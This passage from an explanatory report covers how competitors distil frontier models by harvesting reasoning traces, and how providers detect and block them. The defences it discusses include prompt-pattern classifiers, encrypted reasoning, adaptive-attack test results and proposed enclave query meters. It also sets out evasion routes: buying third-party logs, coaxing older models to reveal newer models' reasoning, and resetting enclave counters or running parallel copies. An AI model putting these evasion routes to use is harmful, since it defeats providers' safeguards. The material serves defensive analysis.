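The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a campaign copied. DeepSeek's campaign used 150,000 exchanges and MiniMax's used 13 million, but a small set of well-chosen reasoning problems could teach a student model more than a large number of routine coding requests.

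### Finding copiers among customers

Providers look for signs of copying in accounts and prompts. Accounts may share a payment method, send requests at coordinated times or use the same network addresses. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest.

Companies can also find clues in the prompts. Anthropic's example is an instruction to Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. An honest customer might well send this. It looks suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. Companies therefore have to compare prompts across accounts. They also share their findings with competitors and cloud providers, because a copier blocked by one company can move to another.

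They also use classifiers, which are models trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning, to block requests or withhold answers. Anthropic puts its own classifier's false-positive rate at less than 0.1 percent. Because most customers are honest, even a rate this low can mean that many of the blocked requests are legitimate. If 1,000 of every million requests were extraction attempts and the classifier caught them all, a rate of 0.1 percent would also block about 1,000 honest requests, half of the total blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, and Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that legitimate users may have to pay too.

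The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful. This is riskier than blocking them, because a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also write that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tests nine defences that change or restrict a model's output, some of which resemble the rounding and noise described earlier.

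### Keeping the reasoning back

Because reasoning traces are so useful for training, providers now concentrate on protecting them. Anthropic shows users a summary of the reasoning and encrypts the full text. For several recent models, according to its help page, only the account that created a block of reasoning or a linked account can use it. If another account sends the block, the service drops it and continues. A copier therefore can't easily move saved blocks to a new account after Anthropic closes the old one. The same rule protects honest users if somebody leaks one of their transcripts.

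Anthropic has also stopped older models from reading the reasoning of some newer ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. This blocks the independent researchers' method of getting a less protected model to reveal a stronger model's reasoning.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that these measures had reduced the data harvested by copiers by an estimated 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the underlying claim, that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic measured this on its own platform, and no outsider has audited the estimate. The estimate covers only reasoning tokens, so copiers might still be collecting many ordinary answers, and it may miss copiers Anthropic hasn't detected. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid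 traffic and doesn't know how long the defences will last.

OpenAI measured its defences by attacking them with automated tools that adapt to the model's responses.

| Attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Recover reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Recover reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If the first row gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, a copier who wants a million traces would need about 1.9 million attempts against the older model and 500 million against the newer one. That many attempts would also be easier to notice. But OpenAI designed and ran the test, and professional attackers may find methods that its automated attackers did not. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI still takes action against thousands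 to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

### Buying other people's conversations

A copier can avoid all this monitoring, and the need for an account, by buying conversations that have already taken place. Many apps and websites pass their users' questions to Claude or GPT and can save the replies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of this kind. The provider has no suspicious pattern to find, because the questions came from real users through legitimate accounts.

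A copier who buys logs can't choose the questions and gets only what the app received. If the provider sent a summary and an encrypted block, the log won't contain readable reasoning. But real questions show what customers want from a model, and they are more varied than prompts a copier writes in bulk. A provider can forbid apps to sell logs, but it would have trouble detecting a sale.

### When the provider can't read the prompts

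Defences that depend on reading prompts conflict with confidential computing, at least in the strict designs described earlier that hide prompts from the provider and save none of them. The table shows how these designs affect the signs of copying.

| Sign of copying | Ordinary API | Hosted enclave with private prompts | Enclave on the customer's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared payment methods and network addresses | Provider can see them | Provider can see them, unless the service also hides who is asking | Provider knows only who the customer is |
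| Number and timing of requests | Provider can see them | Provider can estimate them from encrypted traffic | Only the enclave can count them reliably |
| Text of each prompt | Provider can read it | Only the program in the enclave can read it | Only the program in the enclave can read it |
| Similar prompts from many accounts | Provider can compare them | Enclaves would have to compare them | Machines would have to report to a shared service |

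Anthropic traced the three campaigns against it largely through request metadata and network addresses, and a hosted service could still collect much of this data if prompts were private. It could no longer detect the data-analyst prompt arriving from hundreds of accounts, because an enclave that deletes each conversation cannot compare prompts across accounts.

Even without enclaves, providers struggle to monitor models that run on other companies' servers. Copiers already spread their requests across several cloud platforms. After the July campaign, OpenAI's next step was to give models hosted by partners the same protections as its own services.

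### Counting queries inside the enclave

The owner could put a counter in the program that runs the model. Enclaves, attestation and key brokers already exist, but a tamper-resistant counter that guards against distillation still seems to be a proposal.

Such a meter might work as follows:

1. The owner includes the counter in the approved program, so the attestation fingerprint changes if anyone removes it.
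2. The key broker releases the data key together with a signed allowance, say 10,000 requests.
3. The program subtracts one from the allowance before it answers each request, and stops at zero.
4. To continue, the program asks the owner's server for a new allowance, which the owner can refuse.

The host operator controls the enclave's storage and can try to reset the counter by saving the encrypted state when the allowance is full, sending 9,999 requests, and restarting the program with the old state. To prevent this, the enclave needs a hardware counter that only goes up, or it has to check with the owner's server after each restart. The operator could also start ten copies of the program with the same allowance and send 100,000 requests, so the broker would have to give each copy its own allowance and track how many it has issued.

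Even a perfect count of requests wouldn't show whether an account is copying the model or belongs to a large customer. A company whose 1,000 employees each send 70 requests a day makes 17.5 million requests in 250 working days, more than Anthropic counted in all three campaigns combined. A limit low enough to stop distillation would make the model useless to such a company.

### Filtering queries inside the enclave

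The program has to look at the content to distinguish the two. A classifier could run in the enclave beside the model, read each prompt and answer, and block suspected extraction. Companies already run such classifiers on ordinary servers, and moving one into an enclave would mostly require some extra computing power.

The user then needs to know that the classifier isn't passing their prompts to the provider. The owner could publish the code around the classifier but keep its weights secret so that copiers can't read the screening rules. The published code would let the classifier output only "allow" or "block", which the user could verify through attestation. But users couldn't check what the classifier looks for, and if the provider learned which requests it blocked, a dishonest provider could train it to flag a political topic. Keeping the decision inside the enclave would prevent that,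 but the provider then couldn't close the copier's account.

Comparing accounts is harder. Enclaves could group similar prompts and report a group only when it became very large, for example when more than 100 accounts had together sent 10,000 prompts in it. The provider would learn which accounts were in the group without reading their prompts. A few colleagues asking about the same illness would stay far below the threshold.

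This design would weaken the promise that the enclaves keep nothing, because they would have to store some trace of each prompt long enough to compare it with others. It also wouldn't catch a copier who relays real customers' questions, since those don't resemble one another.

### Copying a model on one's own machine

A customer who runs the model on their own machine needs no fake accounts. At an illustrative 2,000 tokens per second, a single server would produce a billion tokens in less than six days and about 63 billion in a year. The US agencies put the figure for all six Chinese companies at "billions of tokens".

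The Weight Custody Manifest lets the owner refuse to release the key again, but the owner would first need a reason to suspect the customer. Without a meter that reports back, the owner receives no evidence that could provide one. Such a meter needs a connection, and some customers want the model on their own premises so that it can work offline.

Withholding the reasoning still works when the model runs in an enclave, because the enclave can keep the traces inside and release only the final answer. This doesn't require the owner to know who is asking, how often or why. The customer can still train on the answers, and the only technical ways to slow that down are to limit how many answers the enclave gives or to make its answers less useful to everyone.
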